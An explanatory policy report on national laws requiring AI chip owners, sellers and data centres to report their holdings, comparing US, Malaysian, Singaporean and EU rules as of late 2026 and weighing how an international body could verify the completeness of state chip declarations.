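# Domestic reporting laws for AI chips and whether an international body can check compliance

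## What a chip reporting law is and what checking it would mean

A chip reporting law is a national rule that requires those who own, sell or host AI chips to tell their government how many they hold and where. Governments have proposed, adopted and sometimes withdrawn such rules. No international organisation checks whether the records are true. Building one that could is harder than writing the law, because a state may have reasons to misreport its chips to outsiders.

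An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, unlike the chips in ordinary computers and games consoles. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Companies typically mount eight H100s in a server, stack the servers in racks, and link the racks with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one model together. A data centre is the building that houses the racks and supplies their electricity and cooling. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not including cooling.

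Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips alone can mislead. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports operations of different bit lengths, the highest result is used. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so a stock of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. Researchers often measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents instead, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little over two H100-equivalents.

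### Why count chips at all

A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy and send across a border overnight. Chips are much harder to smuggle, because someone has to make, ship, power and cool each one, and training a leading model in a useful time takes a lot of them. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is a very large training run. A thousand H100s would need almost 25 years to do the same work.

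The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and a handful of other firms, including Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei, design most of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones outside China. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and three suppliers make almost all the special memory that sits beside the processor. A government trying to trace chips can therefore start from a short list of sources. However, China is building its own supply chain, and Taiwanese records will not cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers.

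Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, so a state could spread a forbidden project over buildings that each look unremarkable. Even a large secret data centre may be difficult to detect. Chips are also closer to the activity that governments want to regulate, and their narrow supply chain makes them easier to monitor.

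Distributed training also complicates chip counting. If sites with around 5,000 chips can pool their work, inspectors cannot check only a few giant facilities, and Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring may have to reach fairly small ones. They also assume a great deal of political will and an opponent with the resources of a state. Under less demanding assumptions, international verification might be unnecessary. They note that if one country held a secure lead in AI, it could control the most advanced development through domestic law, at least for a while.

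### The chain from owner to inspector

The arrangement has three steps.

1. Owners, sellers and hosts report their chips to a national authority, the government office that enforces the law. It compiles the reports into a registry of chips, owners and locations.
2. The state draws on the registry to make a declaration, its statement to an international body of what chips are on its territory.
3. The international body checks the declaration.

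Nuclear inspection already works in roughly this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states that have renounced nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, which inspectors then measure and keep under surveillance. Baker thinks the comparison with AI is fair in several respects. Both cases involve a nationwide inventory of things with peaceful and dangerous uses, affect companies as well as governments, and have to protect secrets from the inspectors. But states accepted expensive nuclear inspection because they feared nuclear weapons, and Baker judged in 2023 that AI security was too low a priority for them to accept the same burden, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

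People who ask whether a country complies with a chip reporting scheme may be asking whether owners obey the law, whether the state enforces it, or whether the state's declaration is honest. These are easy to confuse, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose one cloud company reports 8,000 chips but does not report another 2,000 in a rented warehouse. The national authority visits sites, compares reports with import papers, and catches the company the following spring. Until then, the state's declared total is 98,000 chips, which is 2,000 too few. The company broke the law, but the state did its job and made its declaration in good faith.

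Suppose every company reports every chip because its lawyers insist, but the national authority consists of two clerks who collect the reports, have never visited a site and would not fine anyone. The declaration is accurate, but only by luck, and an outsider could not tell from reading it whether the authority enforces the law.

Or suppose the companies report fully and the authority audits them thoroughly, so the registry lists all 100,000 chips. The defence ministry then orders 20,000 chips in a military laboratory to be left out of the copy sent abroad. The declaration is false even though the domestic law worked perfectly.

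The cheating company and the defence ministry look much the same to the international body, because in both cases some chips are missing from the declaration, but they call for very different responses. In the company's case, the national authority can help, since it has police powers and local knowledge that foreign inspectors lack. In the ministry's case, the state itself is hiding the chips, and better domestic enforcement would only give it a more accurate list of what to conceal. An international body that only reviewed the national authority's audits might therefore do well against cheating companies and still learn nothing about a cheating government.

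### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, uses the same two terms. Much of the difficulty of checking a chip declaration is in establishing that it is complete.

Suppose a state hands over a list of 100,000 chips, with a serial number, an owner and an address for each. If inspectors go to every address, read every serial number and find that all 100,000 match, they have confirmed that the list is correct about as thoroughly as anyone could.

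The state has at least 100,000 chips. It might have exactly that number, or 120,000, or 200,000, and the inspectors would have seen the same thing in each case, because any extra chips are at addresses nobody gave them. A perfect match is equally likely whether or not there is a hidden stock, so it is not evidence either way. An inspector who thought there was a one-in-five chance of a hidden stock before the visits should still think so afterwards, and more visits to the same addresses would not change that.

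An accurate list is perhaps only slight evidence of a state's good faith, because a government that has decided to hide 20,000 chips has every reason to make the other 100,000 entries correct. An error there would bring inspectors with questions. A few hundred wrong entries don't prove bad faith either, since they may only mean that technicians threw out broken chips and forgot to file the form.

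Checking the list can catch one way of building a hidden stock, called diversion, in which a state declares chips and then moves them somewhere secret. If it does this with 5,000 chips, the entries for the old address become false, and an inspector who visits will find empty racks or decoys. A careful cheat would therefore prefer chips that never appeared on any list. Scher and Thiergart's general approach is to close off that option early by locating the chips at some starting point, either at the factory or through declarations backed by inspection, and monitoring them from then on. Monitoring could rely on cameras and visits, or on the chips reporting their own location, though self-reporting would need better protection against tampering. The scheme would still miss chips that a state bought before monitoring began and left out of its opening declaration.

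The nuclear record suggests this is a practical worry. Baker recounts that IAEA inspections once concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors in Iraq were checking declared sites while the country came close to building a weapon. Governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. Inspectors now look for secret sites by using tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information, then investigating places that look suspicious. Any equivalent for chips has to use information from outside the list, such as factory output, shipping records or electricity use.

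### What a count leaves open

A declaration could be correct and complete and still not show what the chips are being used for. The same 100,000 H100s can be used to train a new model this month, answer questions from the public next month, and run drug simulations after that, with no change to their cabling or serial numbers.

Scher and Thiergart treat checking what chips are used for as a separate goal, which begins only once monitors have located the chips. To show that a data centre is not secretly training a large model, its operator might log every job and let a verifier re-run a sample, which requires a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets. Or the verifier might try to infer the type of job from measurements such as power consumption, though they think this is likely to be difficult if a state is trying to distort the measurements. They also consider limiting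 the data that can flow in and out of small groups of chips, so that each group could be used to answer users but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Most of the methods they survey needed years of research before anyone could use them, but inspectors could begin counting and inspecting chips at once if states let them in.

A trustworthy count of a country's chips shows the most computing the country could do with them in a given time. A country with 1,000 H100-equivalents cannot do in three months the computing that 100,000 would do, whatever its intentions. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve, which Scher and Thiergart list among the core difficulties of verification. A stock that looked harmless when a state declared it may therefore be a concern two years later.

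### Where things stand

No international body has a mandate to do any of this. The nearest thing to a political opening was a joint appeal that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026, around the UN General Assembly in New York. The appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Several outlets reported this as a call by 22 states for an AI version of the IAEA, but the text is more cautious and mentions neither the IAEA nor chips. Its demands on companies concern testing models before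 release, so the verification its signatories had in mind may have had little to do with hardware.

The IAEA comparison came from the two sponsors. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre made it in remarks to the Norwegian press. Stubb told Politico that such a body, inside the UN, was a "personal preference", but he wanted to keep other forms open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counts 26 countries behind the appeal by 25 September.

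The list of signatories matters more for chips than for most subjects. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed at the launch, but the United States and China, where companies design nearly all AI chips and run a very large share of them, did not. In his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

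Even so, Baker's doubt about motivation has weakened. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. It also notes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight", as reported in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He left it to the member states to decide who would provide that oversight and whether it would include counting chips.

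## Reporting rules adopted, proposed or withdrawn so far

An international body would have to start from the records national governments already keep, and at the end of 2026 they keep very few records of AI chips. In 2023 the United States ordered owners of very large clusters to report them, but it dropped the requirement in 2025. It now collects monthly reports on some of the chips exported to five countries. Malaysia has announced that data centres will have to disclose the chips they import, but no bill has yet been introduced in its Parliament. Singapore and the European Union register data centres, but they ask about electricity and reliability rather than chips.

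Governments wrote these rules to enforce export controls, save energy or prevent outages, not to satisfy foreign inspectors. Each rule therefore matters here for the list of chips, if any, that it would give a government.

### Cluster reports in the United States, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to a reporting law for computing hardware inside the United States. It required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) quotes the definition, under which the machines had to be in a single data centre, be connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

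The order did not specify how many bits an operation should have. At 8 bits, the threshold of 10^20 operations per second is roughly 50,500 H100s. At 16 bits, the more common precision for training at the time, it is about 101,000, because an H100 is half as fast. A company with 80,000 H100s in one building could have argued, by counting 16-bit operations, that the order did not apply to it. Hardly anyone owned a cluster of either size in 2023.

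The single-building condition left a larger gap. A company with 400,000 H100s, 40,000 at each of ten sites, would have had nothing to report under either reading, even if fast links let the sites work together.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule to carry out the order. Companies would have reported each quarter on their activities that quarter and their plans for the next six months. The proposal kept the figure of 10^20 but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also ruled out "sparse" performance figures, which chip makers calculate by assuming the chip can skip half of the calculations. It still did not specify the number of bits.

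BIS wanted information mostly about models, including safety test results, and less about clusters. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked BIS to add a registry of individual chips and to require chip makers to report large sales. Without those additions, BIS would have received one total per cluster from the owner and no sales reports to check it against.

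The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who wilfully ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the price of 50,000 H100s, so deterrence would have had to come mostly from the risk of prison.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. BIS had not yet finalised its rule, which was based on the order.

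### The interim rule of November 2026

The main American rule today, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns chips abroad. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same document formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the agency had never enforced.

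The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

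Suppose a cloud company in Brazil owns 40,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese firm. Those 700 chips total about 11 million TPP, so this control does not apply. Renting the firm 100 more would bring the total above 12 million, and the cloud company would need a licence even though no chip would move. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, and whoever possesses them must get the licence, even if someone else imported them.

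WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is also between 67 and 133 times lower than the 2023 cluster threshold, depending on the precision assumed for the older figure. The single-building gap has gone, because data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as one system now count together, even if they are far apart.

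The definition of "aggregate TPP" adds up the ratings of all the chips in a group, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it's unclear whether an operator must combine the computing it provides to separate Chinese customers. Two unrelated customers using 400 H100s each might therefore trigger the rule if counted together but not if counted separately. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to such companies need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, but BIS did not define "significant volume".

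The bigger limitation for counting chips is that the trigger measures access. The calculation leaves out the Brazilian company's other 39,300 chips, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s and no Chinese customers could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

#### Customer checks

Suppliers must also find out how a foreign data centre vets its own customers, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

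The presumption is clever, and a reporting law could borrow it. Ordinarily, if a data centre doesn't answer an official's questions about its chips, the official has to prove that something is wrong. Under the presumption, a data centre that doesn't answer may lose its supplier without such proof.

Suppliers must collect the answers and be able to produce them, but they have no general duty to send them to BIS. The evidence about who uses which chips will therefore mostly stay in the files of many companies, in whatever format each chose. An official could ask for one file in an investigation, but would have trouble combining them all into a registry.

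#### Monthly reports from exporters

Another part of the rule, covering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, includes routine reporting. BIS judged that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", so advanced chips going there now need a licence whatever their use. Shipments are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the shipments are reported every month.

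The exporter must file the report. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Morrison Foerster both assign the duty to the exporter, while Katten's summary assigns it to the American recipients in one place and to the exporter in another. An American cloud company that ships its own chips to its own site in Thailand is the exporter and files the report itself. If it buys servers from a manufacturer that ships them there, the manufacturer would normally file.

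Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, but not serial numbers.

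These are records of shipments, and they go out of date. Suppose a manufacturer sends 8,000 chips in March to an American company's data centre in Malaysia. By the start of April BIS knows the buyer, the product and the number. In July the company moves 2,000 of the chips to another of its sites in the country. Export law counts a move within a country as a transfer only if the user or the use changes, so the company probably doesn't have to report it. It probably doesn't have to report sending 300 failed chips to a recycler either. By December BIS would know roughly how many chips had arrived but much less about where they were.

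Even so, this may be the best data that any government now gets about AI chips in another country. A shipment to one of the five countries generally needs either a licence or a monthly report, and either would give BIS a record. The gaps are chips that arrived before 19 November, shipments under the remaining licence exceptions, smuggled chips, and chips that American export law doesn't reach.

#### Penalties and legal doubts

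The ordinary export-control penalties apply. Mondaq (2026) puts civil fines at up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal cases can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The authorities can generally impose civil fines without showing that a company intended to break the law.

A court could still strike down the rule. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and it had backed a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose everything in the rule without it. That doubt concerns the control on rented computing, so the monthly reports, which are tied to physical shipments, seem less likely to be struck down.

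BIS also says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. When it considers a licence for one of the five countries, it will look at how well that country enforces its own export controls. The United States is therefore already judging other states' enforcement, using its own information and penalties, without needing declarations from them. States that disagree with a judgment have no neutral body to appeal to.

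### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), now close to passing, would let BIS's parent department, the Department of Commerce, keep something much more like a registry. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Press coverage has concentrated on its requirement that exported chips carry a means of verifying their location, but a short enforcement clause matters more for counting chips. Under that clause, the Secretary of Commerce may "maintain a record" of the covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user, and may require licence holders to supply the information.

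The bill as introduced covers any chip on the relevant export-control lists, and any computer containing one, with no minimum quantity, so it would apply even to a single H100. Licence holders would have to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The bill sets no regular reporting date. It also has no separate penalty clause, so the usual export-control penalties would presumably apply.

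The bill is limited as a registry in two ways. It uses the word "may", so a Secretary with other priorities could leave the record empty. It also covers only chips that go abroad, and the interim rule would not count chips that stay in the United States either.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made minimal changes, which suggests that the clause on records survived. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last 50 years, so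 the Act will probably become law soon, but it was not law on 5 December.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is the only country to have announced a law that would generally require data centres to report their chips to their own government. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the law would require them to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that he also wanted to know which operators and large cloud companies were involved in each data centre, and where they were. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were running.

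Johari's reason was that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later sent them abroad again. A count of imports alone would not reveal this, because the chips did arrive. To notice that they had left, the government would need a later count at the same address or a record of departures. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but a company breaking the rules is unlikely to apply for one.

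Electricity figures might help to flag a data centre that imported 10,000 chips but uses hardly any power, but they cannot replace a count of the chips. The technology site Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips in a building from its power use alone. It also noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit.

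Later in November the plan became narrower. In a written reply reported by The Jakarta Post, Johari said the duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls. This saves operators from reporting gaming cards, but it also lets the US government determine which chips Malaysia counts. If the US removed a chip from its list, Malaysian data centres could stop reporting it, and the national total would fall even if every chip stayed in the country. The total might also never include AI chips from suppliers outside US control.

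In the same reply, Johari said that his ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. The analyst Royce Tan found this understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Some operators may not know who is using the machines. In a colocation centre, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines, which they may rent out to someone else. If a law requires the landlord to report, the landlord could count the chips correctly but list the wrong owner, or none.

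For now, an office in Washington may be about to learn more about new chips arriving in Malaysia than the Malaysian government knows. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to cabinet approval, and the bill would probably include the disclosure duty. Malaysia has not yet set a threshold, a reporting interval or a penalty.

### Rules that register buildings

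Singapore's Parliament passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) describes two licences. Operators of data centres with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment will need a licence that sets energy-efficiency standards. Colocation and cloud data centres of at least 10 megawatts will also need a licence covering security and recovery from failures, as will cloud providers with average revenue of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Holders of the security licence must report serious incidents, but neither licence requires them to report how many chips a data centre contains.

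Singapore's lowest licensing level, three megawatts, is enough to run about 4,300 H100s at full load, or fewer once the rest of each server is counted. The 750 H100s that trigger the American rule need only about half a megawatt by the same calculation, so a company could hold several times that number in Singapore without reaching that level. Data centres that a company uses only for its own purposes are exempt from the security licence, whatever their size, and a company training its own models might well have such a data centre.

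Singapore's enforcement powers are stronger than those behind the American cluster reports. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, reports that operators who breach the security and continuity requirements could be fined up to S$1 million or 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Singapore has only about 70 data centres, and about two-thirds of them pass the higher thresholds. A regulator that already licenses those buildings could fairly easily add a question about chips. Officials are still working out the detailed requirements, and the ones they have discussed for computing equipment concern energy efficiency.

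Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report once a year. This threshold is roughly the power draw of 700 H100s, which makes it almost the same as the American one, although the American threshold is set in computing power rather than electricity. Operators report the data centre's name, owner and location, along with its energy use, water use and other measures of efficiency. They do not list AI chips. Each member state sets its own penalties, and data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

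The first reports were due in September 2024, and many operators did not file. Operators who ignore a new form about water and electricity mostly have nothing to hide, and a new chip registry would probably start with similar gaps.

Unlike the others, the European rule puts the reports into a database run by the European Commission, so information about individual data centres passes from 27 countries to a body above them. But the EU has its own courts and can fine its members, which makes it an optimistic model for a new international organisation.

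China's published plans deal with computing capacity rather than chip ownership. In May 2025, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan for linking the country's public computing resources, with common standards and identifiers so that customers can find and use spare capacity. Providers seeking customers have a reason to list their machines, but owners of private or military clusters do not. The resulting list might help Chinese officials plan, but it would be a weak basis for an international declaration.

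### Which rules would count chips by owner

None of the rules in force gives a government a count, by owner, of the AI chips in its own country. The Chip Security Act could produce the most detailed record, chip by chip, but it would be an American record of chips in other countries. Malaysia's law could produce a domestic count if the final text requires both tenants and landlords to report, and covers the chips still in the building as well as those brought in. The cluster reports of 2023 would have named only the very largest owners.

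No rule provides for sending chip data to an international body. The closest thing to sharing is an offer Johari made when announcing the Malaysian law. If the American authorities wanted confirmation about chips, he said, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". Malaysia would answer when asked, and the American authorities would have to take its answer on trust.

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

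| Rule | Who reports what | Threshold | How often | Maximum penalty | Status | Count of chips by owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023), cluster reports | Owners and developers: location and total computing power of each cluster | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre (about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, 101,000 at 16 bits) | No fixed interval in the order | $10,000 or a year in prison | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No: computing power by owner, largest clusters only |
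| BIS proposed rule (2024) | US companies: large clusters, model training and safety tests | 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | Quarterly | As above | Never in force; lost its basis in January 2025 | No: as above |
| BIS interim final rule (2026) | Exporters: shipments to US-headquartered recipients in five countries | None for the reports; 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) for the separate licence on rented computing | Monthly | Civil: about $370,000 or twice the transaction. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force since 19 November 2026 | No: shipments by recipient, with no running stock |
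| US Chip Security Act | Licence holders: suspected diversion, and location and user data if the Secretary asks | None | Promptly after learning of a problem | No clause of its own | In the final defence package; not yet law | Possibly, by end user, for exported chips only |
| Malaysian disclosure law | Data centres: GPU imports and electricity use | Not yet set; only GPUs under US export controls | Not yet set | Not yet set | Government announcement; bill expected in 2027 | Possibly, though by data centre rather than owner |
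| Singapore Digital Infrastructure Bill | Data centres and cloud providers: efficiency and serious incidents | 3 MW, 10 MW or S$100 million in revenue | After each incident; other details not yet set | S$1 million or 10% of Singapore turnover | Parliament passed it in October 2026; detailed rules to follow | No |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres: owner, location, energy and water use | 500 kW | Yearly | Each member state decides | In force; first reports fell due in September 2024 | No |

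## Deciding who must report, which chips, and when

A government that wants to know how many AI chips each owner has will have to write a new law. The drafters must decide who files reports, what each record contains and which holdings are small enough to exempt. They also need a plan for the millions of chips that companies bought before reporting began.

### Sellers, owners or landlords

Chip makers are the easiest to regulate, because there are so few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies keep a registry tracking each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, argued before the 2024 US election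 that registering chips when they are made would need only two or three American vendors to take part. Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them.

Belfield's list mixes sellers with very large buyers, so a sale from Nvidia to Microsoft would appear in two reports. Resales between smaller companies might not appear in any. Suppose Nvidia sells 8,000 H100s to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a distributor, which sells them to a cloud company in Texas. Only Nvidia is on the list, so no one would have to report the sales after the first. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this kind of chain as typical, sometimes with several layers of resellers.

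Belfield proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing. Resellers would then have a good reason to report sales quickly. They would also have a reason to report fake sales, so the buyer should have to confirm each transfer before the registry changes.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the people who hold the chips, rather than the sellers, declare them, subject to inspection. These declarations would cover chips that changed hands years ago and record their locations, which a seller may never learn. But they would rely on honest reporting from the holders with the most reason to conceal their chips.

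Under the CNAS proposal, whoever owned the chips beforehand would have to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or address within three months, if a foreign place or company was involved. Moves between two buildings of the same company would count, as would transfers between affiliates. BIS would therefore learn of moves abroad that the monthly export reports miss. However, the proposal does not require an initial count of existing chips, so a company that bought 50,000 H100s in 2024 and left them in Ohio would never file anything.

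Data-centre operators know the address, the tenants and the electricity supply, but often not what is inside a tenant's locked cage. It therefore makes sense for each group to report only what it knows first-hand: sellers report sales, owners report chips, and data-centre operators report tenants and power. The authority can then compare the three sets of reports. CNAS expects the cost to be minor for large sellers, which probably track most of this information already. If a legislature would accept a reporting duty for only one group, owners are probably the best choice, because only they know where every chip is today.

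### What goes in a record

A record for each chip could look like this, with invented names and numbers.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chip type | Nvidia H100, 80 GB |
| Serial number | 1654923007812, in server 40417 |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Alder Compute Ltd; Alder Holdings plc |
| Site and its operator | Unit 6, Canal Road, Leeds; Northgate Data Halls |
| Date installed | 14 March 2027 |
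| Last transfer | Bought from Tarn Servers Ltd on 2 March 2027; buyer confirmed on 5 March |
| Status | Working |
| Last update | 30 June 2027 |

Most of these fields appear in the draft regulation that CNAS attached to its proposal. The draft calls for the most tamper-resistant serial number that someone can read on the device. The chip's own number matters because technicians swap failed chips between servers, and a list of servers would not show those swaps. Records for a national stock of 100,000 chips would fit on one sheet of an ordinary spreadsheet.

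*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty whose register would also describe the connections between chips. These connections are worth recording, but once per site is enough.

The following events should trigger an update:

- A chip leaves the factory or enters the country, and the maker or importer opens its record.
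- The owner sells it, gives it away or transfers it to an affiliate.
- The owner installs it or moves it to another address.
- The owner leases it to one customer for a long period.
- A merger or takeover changes the owner's ultimate parent.
- It fails, goes away for repair or comes back.
- Someone loses or steals it.
- It leaves the country.
- The owner destroys it.

CNAS leaves out leases, which is understandable because cloud companies rent chips by the hour and reporting every rental would swamp the registry. But a customer who leases 5,000 chips for three years controls them about as fully as an owner would. A rule covering only exclusive leases longer than, say, 90 days would avoid most of the paperwork.

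Reporting laws need careful rules for chip destruction. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction and issued a certificate. Without such a rule, a company with 100,000 chips could report 3% of them as scrap every year and send 3,000 working chips elsewhere, and the paperwork would look normal.

#### How quickly to report

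The two drafts differ a great deal on timing. Scher and colleagues want 14 days' notice before any transfer, approval before it goes ahead, and a fresh register at least every 90 days. The CNAS draft requires a report by the end of the calendar month after the transfer, so a company that moved chips on 1 March could wait until 30 April to report it.

A sixty-day reporting deadline could give smugglers time to move chips before BIS receives a report of their arrival. CNAS retells a case, first reported by The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. The chips stayed in a rented Malaysian data centre for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect, and then went to China.

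Smugglers would not give advance notice, but requiring it for large shipments would make any unannounced one a violation in itself, and a customs officer could stop it without first proving where it was going. Advance notice would be impractical for repairs. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, technicians would be replacing about 14 a day. A workable law might require advance notice for large moves, a monthly report for everything else, and a full recount every quarter.

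### How small a holding to ignore

A threshold spares small owners the paperwork, but the published figures vary about a hundredfold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four gave numbers, three of which set a limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues would cover any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would regulate hardware from 10^17 operations per second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18.

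The table converts these and several other triggers into H100s. The last column shows how long that many chips would take to perform 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. This calculation uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at about half of an H100's maximum 8-bit speed.

| Trigger | Where it comes from | Approximate H100s | Days to 10^24 operations |
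|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues | 16 | 731 |
| 10^17 operations per second | *A Narrow Path* | 50 to 100, depending on precision | 117 to 234 |
| More than 100 items moved in three months | CNAS | 100 single-chip items, or 800 chips in eight-chip servers | 117, or 15 |
| 10^18 operations per second | *Keep the Future Human* | 500 to 1,000, depending on precision | 12 to 23 |
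| 12 million TPP | US interim rule of 2026 | 750 | 16 |
| 1 megawatt | A round figure, for comparison | 1,000 | 12 |
| 26.9 million TPP a year | Exception in the AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 7 |

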